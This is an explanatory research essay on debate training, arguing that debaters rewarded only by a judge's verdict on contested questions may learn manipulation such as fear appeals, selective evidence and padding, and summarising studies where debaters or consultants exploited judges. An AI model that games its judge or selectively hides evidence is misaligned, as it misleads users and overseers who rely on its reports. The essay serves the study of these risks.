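# Manipulation skills learned by AI debaters trained on judges' verdicts about contested questions

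## How debate training works and what changes without an answer key

Debate is a method of training or questioning AI systems in which two of them argue opposing sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a language model, and usually knows less than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. A person who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still be able to follow two experts attacking each other's answers and learn enough to choose between them.

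Researchers have mostly tried debate on questions with a known right answer, such as mathematics problems. Much of what people argue about has no answer key. On those questions, a debater can win with a better argument, but also with emotional framing, a lopsided choice of facts or an appeal to what the judge already believes, and the training signal is the same in each case. No published study appears to have directly tested whether debaters learn such habits and would bring them into conversations with ordinary users. A direct test would involve training opposed debaters by reinforcement learning on contested questions and then trying them out on people. Existing experiments each cover part of that design.

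### Learning from a judge's verdicts

A language model gives different responses to the same prompt on different tries, and reinforcement learning uses this variation. The model writes several responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. The reward doesn't indicate why a response scored well, and over many repetitions the model drifts towards whatever earns reward.

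A program can score a model's solution to a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the correct one, but in debate training the judge does the scoring. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The same model writes a solution as "Alice" and criticises it as "Bob". A weaker model reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice should win. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes for Alice, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The training also penalises faulty formatting and overlong critiques. A verdict reward is one that depends only on how far the judge sides with the debater.

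Suppose two debaters argue for and against a city's proposed ban on private cars in its centre. A judge model votes ten times and sides with the ban seven times, so the debater in favour receives a reward of 0.7 and its opponent 0.3. If 0.7 is more than the first debater usually gets on this question, the next training update makes everything it did in that transcript more likely, including both its careful estimate of how far air pollution would fall and the story about a girl on a bicycle that followed. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, the judge's weights stay frozen, so if such stories sway the judge, the debaters can exploit this for the whole run.

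### The debate game and its premise

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction in ordinary language such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Training uses self-play, in which the model debates itself or a copy of itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace.

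"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob responds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about the passport, and the exchange brings it up when it matters. The debaters follow only the line of argument that decides the answer instead of listing every consideration for and against each place, which keeps the debate short enough for a person to read.

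Debate training depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, a debater that lies will lose more often than it wins, because its opponent has a strong incentive to expose the lie, and training will push both debaters away from lying. The hope is that they reach an equilibrium, a state in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy, where both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

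They offered two kinds of support for it, the first of which is a theorem. The theorem replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* that reads a question *q* and some statements, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. With a single speaker, the answer to *q* is yes if there is some statement *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. With an opponent, there must be an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y*. This stricter test lets an equally fast judge settle harder questions. With more turns, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the theorem lets its user choose the judge to fit the problem, while a real judge has fixed habits and blind spots. And if the argument over the car ban comes down to whether an hour of quiet for residents outweighs ten minutes saved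 by drivers, nobody can write an algorithm to check that last step.

The other support is a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. It was right 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels and the dishonest one had to declare its false digit in advance. The players chose pixels by search, without any training. They also could not misreport a pixel, which matters because Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the material the debaters reveal cannot be a lie.

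Irving and colleagues acknowledged that it is easy to believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, where people may not be willing to give up a mistaken moral sentiment. They also admitted that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. They answered that no agent has to lie, because each picks its own position, and that judges can be instructed to punish misleading statements once the opponent has exposed them. This answer is weaker for the many later experiments that assign the sides, and it also depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues themselves describe a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, but the judge may still be swayed by the emotional one.

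After training, the debate can be dropped because only the opening answers are needed. A user might therefore talk to a model trained through thousands of debates and never see an opponent. Debate training differs from inference-only experiments, in which researchers prompt existing models to debate without changing their weights. These experiments are much cheaper to run and make up a large part of the literature. They can show which arguments sway a given judge today, but they don't establish what a model would learn from being rewarded for swaying that judge.

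Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings. A model trained this way may learn to sound truthful when raters cannot tell whether it is. Their experiment used human experts, who had read a short story that the judge had not. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who was randomly assigned to defend the right answer or a wrong one. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and this gap measures what an opponent adds. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the two methods did not differ. An assistant in a private conversation is more like the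 consultant than the debater, because nobody else is there to contradict it.

### Three kinds of contested question

An answer key is an independent record of the correct answers that someone can use to check the judges' verdicts. A contested question is one that informed people disagree about and that has no answer key in training. In practice, an experimenter could obtain an answer key for some of the questions called contested but not for others.

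Some contested questions are about facts that the public disputes although experts agree, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. These fit the definition only loosely, but they divide judges just as the others do. The experimenter can use the expert consensus as an answer key, keeping it out of the training reward and using it only to score the judge afterwards. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Rahman and colleagues, who chose controversial claims about COVID-19 and the climate, and judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views.

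Other questions are empirical and still open, such as whether a car ban would reduce shops' revenue in a particular city over five years. Informed people can disagree about this in good faith, and there is no answer key yet. An experimenter could wait for the result, or use a city where the result is already known and hide it from the debaters and the judge.

Some contested questions are about values, such as whether quieter streets matter more than the freedom to drive into town. An experimenter can record what most people think, but a debater that persuades the judge to disagree with the majority has not necessarily made the judge wrong. Carro and colleagues used questions of this kind, mostly moral dilemmas, and say they could not compute the judge's accuracy.

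The car ban involves all three. Its supporters may appeal to the warming effect of exhaust gases, a forecast about shops and a view of what streets are for, sometimes in one sentence. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe human values as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". They add that these values are so entangled with facts that nobody can cleanly separate the two. A debater losing on the shop figures can therefore switch to the meaning of public space, where its claims can't be checked against figures.

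Without an answer key, researchers mainly lose a way to measure the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to monitor the judge, though never to reward the debaters. They tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the solutions, and took a drop in it as a sign that the model was exploiting the judge. When they trained the model without an opponent, its reward kept rising while its solutions became less accurate, so the training would have looked successful to anyone who saw only the reward.

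A developer can also use the same record to decide when to stop training. If accuracy rises and then falls, the developer keeps the version from the peak. Without an answer key, the developer can't see the peak, and Kenton and colleagues stress that training past it is harmful. They list subjective value judgements among the tasks where developers would face this problem. Self-play makes the problem even harder to see. The two debaters' rewards always add up to one, so their average stays at one half throughout training, whatever the debaters learn.

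Lying is also harder to define without an answer key. When there is a key, the experimenter can assign one debater to defend the wrong answer and count how often it wins. Carro and colleagues point out that lying must otherwise mean arguing against one's own belief, which requires first establishing what a model believes. Results from tasks with checkable answers do not solve these problems by themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied programming and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and they warn that their findings are not evidence about fuzzier domains without further validation.

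### Persuasion and manipulation

Winning a debate requires persuasion, which is not wrong in itself. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or an action that the target could in principle resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the target's decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation, but a debater can also manipulate a judge without deception, for example by playing on the judge's guilt.

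*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Gemini 3 Pro with human participants, builds on these definitions but adds that manipulation is deliberate. That requirement is hard to apply to a trained debater. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) explains that, on the usual view, AI systems have no intentions, yet what they write may manipulate people. A debater that has drifted towards frightening stories because they won debates need not have intended anything. The 2024 wording avoids this problem because it defines manipulation by a text's likely effect on its reader's reasoning, so it is more useful for judging the results of training.

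Both papers also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A debater can manipulate a judge into a correct verdict, and even if there were an answer key, checking the verdict against it would not reveal the manipulation.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that fair persuasion is hard to separate from manipulation in practice. Consider a debate on whether prisons should abolish long solitary confinement, in which one side gives a true and moving account of what a prisoner suffered. A checklist might flag the account because it will stir the judge; appeals to guilt and fear are among the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted. But the suffering is part of what the question is about, and a judge who felt nothing reading the account would have understood the case less well. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that sound deliberation includes relevant emotional information.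 By their definitions, the account is rational persuasion as long as it is accurate and the debater does not present a rare case as typical. It becomes manipulation if the debater adds that a vote for the other side would put the next suicide on the judge's conscience. That sentence adds no information about prisons and works by making it painful to consider the opposing case.

The car ban case is hard for the opposite reason. The debater in favour cites three cities where shop takings rose after a ban but leaves out five where they fell. Every figure is correct, and the argument contains hardly any emotion. This is selective evidence, meaning true statements chosen to give a misleading overall picture. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion, though they rate the group it belongs to as an intermediate risk, below outright deception. *Beyond Accuracy*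 (2025), a critique of the European Union's AI Act, argues that accurate outputs can still mislead, and that their accuracy then masks the manipulation. According to *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, counting false statements misses omissions that leave the same false impression, which is a problem for an auditor who has only a transcript.

But a debater's job is to argue one side. Even the information cards that Akbulut and colleagues gave to their control group, who never talked to a model, favoured one option. Whether citing only the three cities is manipulation depends on what the judge takes them to be. A judge who knows that an opponent with the same data is about to reply has no reason to treat them as a fair sample, and the omission does little harm if the reply comes. If the opponent doesn't mention the five cities the debater left out, or has no turn left, or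 if the debater presents the three as "the evidence from other cities", the judge ends up with a false belief based on true statements, which is deception by the definitions above. The same speech is therefore more dangerous in a consultancy than in a debate, and more dangerous still when the listener is a user who does not know that the speaker is arguing for one side.

### Four checks that need no answer key

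An experimenter who cannot say which verdict is right can still test whether the wording of the speeches influenced it. An editor rewrites the speeches on the car ban in flat prose, keeps every claim and figure, and gives them to a fresh judge. There is reason to expect the verdict to change, since El-Sayed and colleagues cite the finding that people see a medical treatment differently when they read about survival rates instead of death rates, although the data are identical. Carro and colleagues used a related test on the debaters, paraphrasing 300 scenarios and keeping only the 145 on which every model kept its original stance. The test needs care where feeling is part of the evidence, because a flat version of the prisoner's story may lose some of its content along with its emotional force.

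Swapping the speaking order is simpler. Irving and colleagues suggested running each debate twice, with each side going first once, and Carro and colleagues found a marked advantage for whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns. If the ban wins only when its supporter speaks last, the judge did not decide on the ban's merits. When the second speaker replies to the first, the experimenter has to rerun the debate from the start, because reversing the finished speeches would put replies before the claims they answer. A verdict that stays the same in both orders rules out only an effect of order, since a frightening story can sway the judge whether it is told first or second.

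Debaters can also argue from a fixed record, which makes an audit possible. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, the software highlighted verbatim quotations from the story, so the judge knew which words were genuine. For the car ban, the record might be a file of traffic counts, air measurements and shop takings from eight cities. An auditor reads the speeches twice, first for claims that the file contradicts and then for omitted entries that would have changed the overall impression. The second reading catches the selective use of the three favourable cities. The auditor has to judge which omissions are material, and the file contains nothing about the value of quiet streets.

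In the last check, the experimenter tells the judge how the debate was won, for example by disclosing the five missing cities or pointing out that the bicycle story came from another country, and the judge votes again. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes to classify a statement as deceptive or manipulative by its effect on the people it addresses, and the second vote gives some evidence of that effect. The second vote also suits questions of value better than the audit does, since reflection is part of what Irving and Askell mean by values. If the judge learns why the prisoner's story was so moving and still thinks it should count, there is little reason to call the story a trick.

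But the disclosure is itself persuasion, and whoever writes it can slant it. Judges may also stick to their first verdict out of pride, or drop it merely because the question suggests they should. *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI's post about Irving and Askell's paper, acknowledges that people's answers to questions about their own values may be unreliable. One precaution is to give some judges an equally critical account of how the losing side argued. If they change their minds as often as the other judges, the second vote has measured their suggestibility.

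## Why rewarding the judge's verdict can select for manipulation

Checks like these could establish that a trick decided one debate, but not that training makes such tricks more common. The argument that it does has four premises: the reward depends only on the verdict; verdicts depend partly on features of a speech that have no bearing on its merits; some of those features are easier for a model to learn than better argument; and the opponent does not fully cancel the advantage they give. If all four hold, training will make such features more common in the debater's speeches even if no developer wants them there.

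### Evidence for and against each premise

Anyone with access to the training code can check whether the reward depends only on the verdict. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, one model argued for both answers to a reading question. The reward for each speech was the difference between the judge model's scores for the two answers, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. The researchers also added points from a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a response, but found in further experiments that they didn't need it. The reward would no longer depend only on the verdict if it subtracted points for a misleading omission however the judge voted, but then someone would have to identify the omissions. More accurate verdicts would not be enough to prevent manipulation. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point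 out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict leaves a debater free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

Judge exploitation means winning through features that have no bearing on the merits, and there is direct evidence that human judges are open to it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates from four detective stories, with one speaker accusing the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles. One style exploited anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one hears first. The others used logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or length. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct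 answer. The styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The true and false sides used them equally often, so the shift can't be explained by which side had the better case.

The experiment's estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so they may have persuaded partly on merit. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models and put off none of them, so ordinary jargon or padding would probably have less effect. But debate training also selects for whatever sways a judge, so the screened speeches may represent a trained debater better than unscreened ones would.

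On contested questions, an emotional appeal can help or hurt. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models act as jurors in controversial criminal cases and read emotional statements by the defendant. The statements could work for or against the defendant, and ideology or affinity with the defendant drove the jurors' decisions. Carro and colleagues likewise found that the judge's prior beliefs play a significant role on subjective questions. Training would therefore favour emotional appeals only if they worked on the judge being used. If rewriting many speeches in flat prose did not change a judge's verdicts, the premise that emotional appeals sway verdicts would fail for that judge.

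How easily a model learns a behaviour depends on how often it already does it and how reliably the behaviour is rewarded. A better estimate of how a car ban would affect air quality helps in debates about that ban. A frightening story about a child can help there and in debates about prisons, vaccines and school meals, so many more training updates reinforce it. Kenton and colleagues say that convincing a model judge is often easier than doing the task correctly. Researchers could use training logs to test whether manipulation is also easier to learn on contested questions. It would support this idea if frightening stories multiplied early in training while the accuracy and relevance of claims lagged behind, and count against it if the claims improved first and the stories stayed rare. Researchers who trained a prosecutor model to persuade a juror have collected this kind of evidence by measuring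 how much reward particular tactics received.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that when models judged answers to questions about images, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted their judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Such judges are easy to mislead, but if an ordinary explanation works as well as deliberate persuasion, rewarding the verdict does little to select for skill at deliberate persuasion.

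The premise about the opponent is the hardest to assess because opponents clearly have some effect. Kenton and colleagues kept the judge's verdicts accurate in mathematics training by adding an opponent, but they also consider judge exploitation "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Liu and colleagues' experiment can't settle this because they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody replied to the jargon or pointed out the fallacies. A better test would have the same capable opponent answer a manipulative speech and a balanced one, then compare the two speeches' win rates. If the manipulative speech did no better, the premise would be false for that style.

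### How a small advantage changes the mix of styles

Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the old one. A small β makes drifting cheap. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) calls the solution to this problem well known, and Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give it for the case where the reward is a win rate. Applied to styles of argument, it reads:

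new share of a style ∝ old share × exp(win rate / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 100%. The formula gives the mix of styles that maximizes the reward minus the penalty. Moving a little more probability onto a style with win rate *w* raises the reward by *w* per unit moved, and raises the penalty by β × ln(new share / old share) plus a constant that is the same for every style. At the best mix, *w* − β × ln(new share / old share) must be equal for all styles, because otherwise moving probability from one style to another would still increase the reward minus the penalty. Solving for the new share gives the exponential.

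Suppose a debater argues for the car ban in three styles, with β = 0.1. Suppose also that each style's win rate stays fixed throughout training and that all speeches in a style are equally likely to win. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Style of argument | Starting share | Win rate | Share after training | Win rate against a good opponent | Share after training against a good opponent |
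|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60% | 50% | 28% | 50% | 64% |
| Selective | 30% | 60% | 38% | 50% | 32% |
| Fear-based | 10% | 70% | 34% | 40% | 4% |

Only the gaps between win rates matter. A lead of 10 points multiplies a style's share, relative to balanced argument, by *e*, or about 2.7, and a lead of 20 points multiplies it by *e*², or about 7.4. The starting shares of 60, 30 and 10 become weights of 60, 81.5 and 73.9, which rescale to 28, 38 and 34%. Fear-based argument wins most often but ends up less common than selective argument because it started out rarer. The debater's overall win rate rises only from 55% to about 61%, although the share of balanced speeches falls from 60% to 28%.

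The final shares depend heavily on β. At β = 1 they would hardly change, ending at 57, 31 and 12%, while at β = 0.05 they would end at 7, 27 and 66%.

Against a good opponent, fear-based speeches now lose more often than balanced ones, and training nearly eliminates them. Selective speeches win exactly as often as balanced ones, so they stay half as common, as they were at the start. An opponent that takes away the advantage of selective evidence stops it from spreading, but training would eliminate it only if selective speeches lost more often than balanced ones.

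The same arithmetic gives a sense of scale for Liu and colleagues' result. If a style starts at 10% of outputs and leads everything else by 8.6 points, then with β = 0.1 it would grow to about 21%, with a range of about 13% to 31% across the confidence interval. This calculation only converts their estimate and can't replace a training experiment, which they did not run.

Real training can depart from the formula. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty deliberately leaves some probability on plausible outputs with lower rewards, so balanced speeches would not vanish. It also notes that an output the starting model never produces carries an infinite penalty. The formula therefore describes how training amplifies habits already present. It also assumes that training finds the best mix. When Zhang and Ranganath trained language models on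 several versions of this objective, optimisation success predicted the final win rate better than the choice of β did. Some of the trained models lost to their starting model more often than not. The formula gives the direction in which training pushes the model, but in a real run the model may change less than the formula predicts, or unevenly.

### Why the verdicts can look balanced

In self-play the opponent also learns, so win rates don't stay fixed. Suppose the debaters have only two styles, balanced and frightening. A frightening speech beats a balanced one 70% of the time, and two speeches in the same style each win half the time. Switching from balanced to frightening then raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 points, from 50% to 70% against a balanced speech and from 30% to 50% against a frightening one. If 10% of speeches are frightening at the start and β is 0.1, that share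 rises to about 45%. But the same model plays both sides, so both make the switch and each still wins half its debates.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the general case, in which each player's best mix depends on the other's. A pair of equations then replaces the single formula, and both players end with the same mix.

The score is even because the two rewards add up to one, and it can hide a large change in the model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on summarising text. A judge model preferred the summaries of a model trained by self-play to those of its starting model 98.3% of the time, yet the trained model scored 0.500 against itself. Its summaries may have been better, but it would have scored the same against itself if they had become more appealing to the judge without being better.

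An even record in the car ban debates could easily mislead a developer into thinking the judge is weighing both sides fairly. Breaking the verdicts down by side might not reveal the manipulation either. If supporters of the ban win 55% of the debates before training and both sides become equally good at frightening the judge, supporters may still win 55% afterwards.

A developer can see the growth in skill by having the trained model debate an opponent that lacks it. In the two-style example, the trained model would beat its starting version in about 57% of debates. The Anthropic researchers set debaters from different stages of training against each other and computed Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by whom they beat. A rising rating shows that a debater has become more persuasive, but a developer would still have to read the speeches to find out how. When the debaters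 have unequal roles, the verdicts can also give a warning. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit on the critic, it came to win on almost every problem.

### Objections and replies

Opponents can expose tricks, for example by naming the five cities that a debater left out, but training rewards this only if it changes the verdict. Explaining why a story is unrepresentative also takes words that the opponent could have used for its own case. If a counter-story about a shopkeeper who lost everything wins more debates than a patient correction, training will favour the counter-story. The judge must also be able to use the correction. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference between judges in its title, and judges in debate training are often weaker AI models.

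Kenton and colleagues mostly don't care what tricks the critic uses, as long as its attacks improve the first speaker's opening answer, because that answer is all they keep after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt, and they accept that it may lie. This is reasonable when the product is a solution to a mathematics problem. But in their set-up one model plays both roles, so rewarding the critic's habits also changes the weights of the model that users will eventually talk to. Those habits may or may not transfer to the answers it gives users.

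Developers could also improve the judge. The Anthropic researchers trained theirs to predict the correct answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw only the question and the two possible answers stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from reading the debates better. Contested questions have no answer key to train on. A developer could train the judge on questions that do have one and then use it on those that don't, and the researchers proposed testing this with a held-out task whose answers they would know. Success on that test would be encouraging for open factual questions, but less so for a debate over whether quiet streets matter more than convenience, where it is unclear what accuracy would mean.

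Training a judge to resist persuasion has its own drawback, because a judge who dismisses every frightening story would also dismiss the true ones. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision-makers, notes that a judge who never yields to a compelling argument is as bad as one who always sides with the best advocate.

Using several judges should help when their weaknesses differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five language models on pairs of answers in which one was padded out. Three favoured the longer answer, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one at −0.12. Averaging the five scores would partly offset these biases but still favour length, by between 0.15 and 0.19. A debater facing the whole panel would gain less from padding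 and would have to look for weaknesses that most of the judges share. Models and people may also share some weaknesses, since speeches that Liu and colleagues had screened on language models later swayed human judges. Presenting the answers in both orders, a standard remedy, made three of the models in *Judging the Judges* less accurate on deliberately misleading examples, by 6.5 to 11.1 points.

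Another objection, which is correct, is that appeals to feelings and values can be a legitimate part of the argument on a value question, as the prisoner's story was in the debate on solitary confinement. Some of the fear-based speeches, whose share grew from 10 to 34% in the worked example, might describe a real danger accurately, and that part of the growth would be an improvement. But a debater gets the same reward for winning with an accurate account of the danger as for winning with one that makes a rare accident sound routine. If the exaggerated account frightens judges more, training will favour it, even though both accounts appeal to the same legitimate concern.

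The last objection is that a value question may have no merits apart from what would persuade a reflective judge. In that case it seems to make no sense to say that verdicts respond to "features besides merit", and a debater that learns to persuade is learning to argue well. But the reward comes from an actual judge at the moment of voting, who may be tired or may not know that the story came from another country. If merit is whatever would persuade the same judge after learning such things and thinking them over, a debater can exploit any difference between that verdict and the actual one. The four-premise argument still works on this view, with "merit" redefined as what holds up on reflection.

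But the reply requires a definition of reflection, and that definition can't simply exclude every influence the researcher dislikes. A clever enough debater might also change a judge's values so thoroughly that the judge would endorse the change after any amount of reflection. Whether that would be manipulation depends on how the debater changed them, so a test based only on the judge's settled opinion would miss it. Two judges who start from different values may also reflect carefully and still disagree about the car ban. Such questions have no single ranking of arguments by merit, and a debater that tailors its case to what a particular judge cares about on reflection has not exploited that judge.

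## Debaters optimised on reading-comprehension questions

Two studies from 2024 tested whether more persuasive debaters leave a judge better or worse informed, using short stories and questions with known answers. In both, the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Hopes for debate training rested largely on this result, because it suggested that developers could get more accurate verdicts by rewarding models for persuading the judge, without needing an answer key.

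Both studies took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test built on long texts. Two debaters read a story and defend different answers, one correct and the other the most tempting wrong one. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge never sees the story, and software marks the quotations that match the text. In one debate from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the debaters disagree about why a family is travelling together. One says they are missionaries and quotes a character who hopes to build a community and have many children. The other says they want to make money and quotes the grandfather's boast about his fortune. Both quotations are real, so the judge has to decide which one bears on the question.

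### More persuasive debaters without further training

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) chose science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that judges would have no prior knowledge to draw on. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the readers who saw the text for 45 seconds got it right.

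The debaters became more persuasive without any change to their weights. In best-of-N sampling, a debater writes N versions of its next argument and another model picks the most promising one. GPT-4-Turbo made the choice here and, like the judge, had not read the story. It saw each version next to a stock reply from an imaginary opponent and estimated how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer. Some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism from another model, which worked less well. Neither method used the correct answers. Best-of-N sampling therefore resembles rewarding debaters for winning the judge's verdict, although it can only select among arguments that the model already produces.

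Khan and colleagues entered 20 such debaters in a tournament on 291 questions and gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the wrong answer. If the correct side's rating is *A* points higher, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*A*/400)), so a 200-point lead corresponds to 76% correct verdicts. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then debated a copy of itself on different questions, and GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

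In the main test with people, debaters and consultants used the best of 16 arguments. Twenty-one judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right in 88% of the debates and 78% of the consultancies. In a separate experiment with 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with only the question and answers. A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate was still much less helpful than access to the text.

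The evidence linking debaters' persuasiveness to judges' accuracy comes mainly from model judges. People were also less accurate when they judged debates by two weaker models, but their accuracy was very similar for both models despite a large gap in the models' ratings. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models differ in what persuades them.

### Why stronger consultants misled the judge

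In consultancy, the same optimisation made the model judge less accurate, partly because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Let *c* be the share of correct consultants that the judge agrees with and *w* the share of wrong ones. The consultants' win rate is (*c* + *w*)/2, and the judge's accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *w*)/2. If consultants win 90% of the time, the judge must agree with at least 80% of the wrong ones, even if it agrees with every correct one, and its accuracy can't exceed 60%. According to Arnesen and colleagues, Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Debate has no such ceiling, because any persuasive skill that both sides share cancels out.

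Optimisation also helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones. That left more room for improvement in defending wrong answers, and the improvements could include deception.

They found that in 74% of the human judges' wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted genuine passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. Software that checks quotations can't catch this selectivity. If the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, that could mean that none existed or that the consultant was hiding it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*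 (2026) describes the same problem in Michael and colleagues' consultancies with human experts.

People made fewer mistakes in debates, probably in large part because an opponent could supply the missing passage. But in 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26% it had not responded adequately to the other side.

The debaters could also have kept exploiting the judge as accuracy rose, because a trick that helps both sides equally leaves the correct side's lead unchanged. Length was one such trick, since GPT-4-Turbo gave higher ratings to debaters told to write longer arguments. Khan and colleagues removed most of the advantage by capping arguments at 150 words. They also had to rewrite the judge's instructions, because at first it gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. They found these weaknesses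 by looking for them, but a debater under training might find others before researchers do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that debaters later trained on mathematics did learn to exploit their judge.

### Training by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues did change the debaters' weights. They first taught a small open model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, to debate by training it to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human judges' verdicts because the unmodified model sided with consultants 72% of the time even before the consultants were trained.

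During training, the model wrote two versions of a speech for the same side. The debate then continued separately from each version, and the judge's average confidence in that side at the end became the version's reward. Arnesen and colleagues used a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs. For two versions with rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model's target was to prefer the first with probability

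σ(7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

If one speech left the judge 80% confident and the other 60%, the target was about 80%. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was β = 0.5. A model that met its targets exactly would make a speech with a 10-point lead about four times as likely relative to its rival, since e^(7 × 0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 4.1. In the earlier example, a 10-point lead multiplied a style's share by 2.7, so the pressure assumed there was, if anything, milder.

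The training set had 1,252 questions and the test set had 433. The final model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the final model debated itself than when the starting version did. Training also raised the share of verdicts in consultants' favour from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy with them did not improve. The experiment had no human judges.

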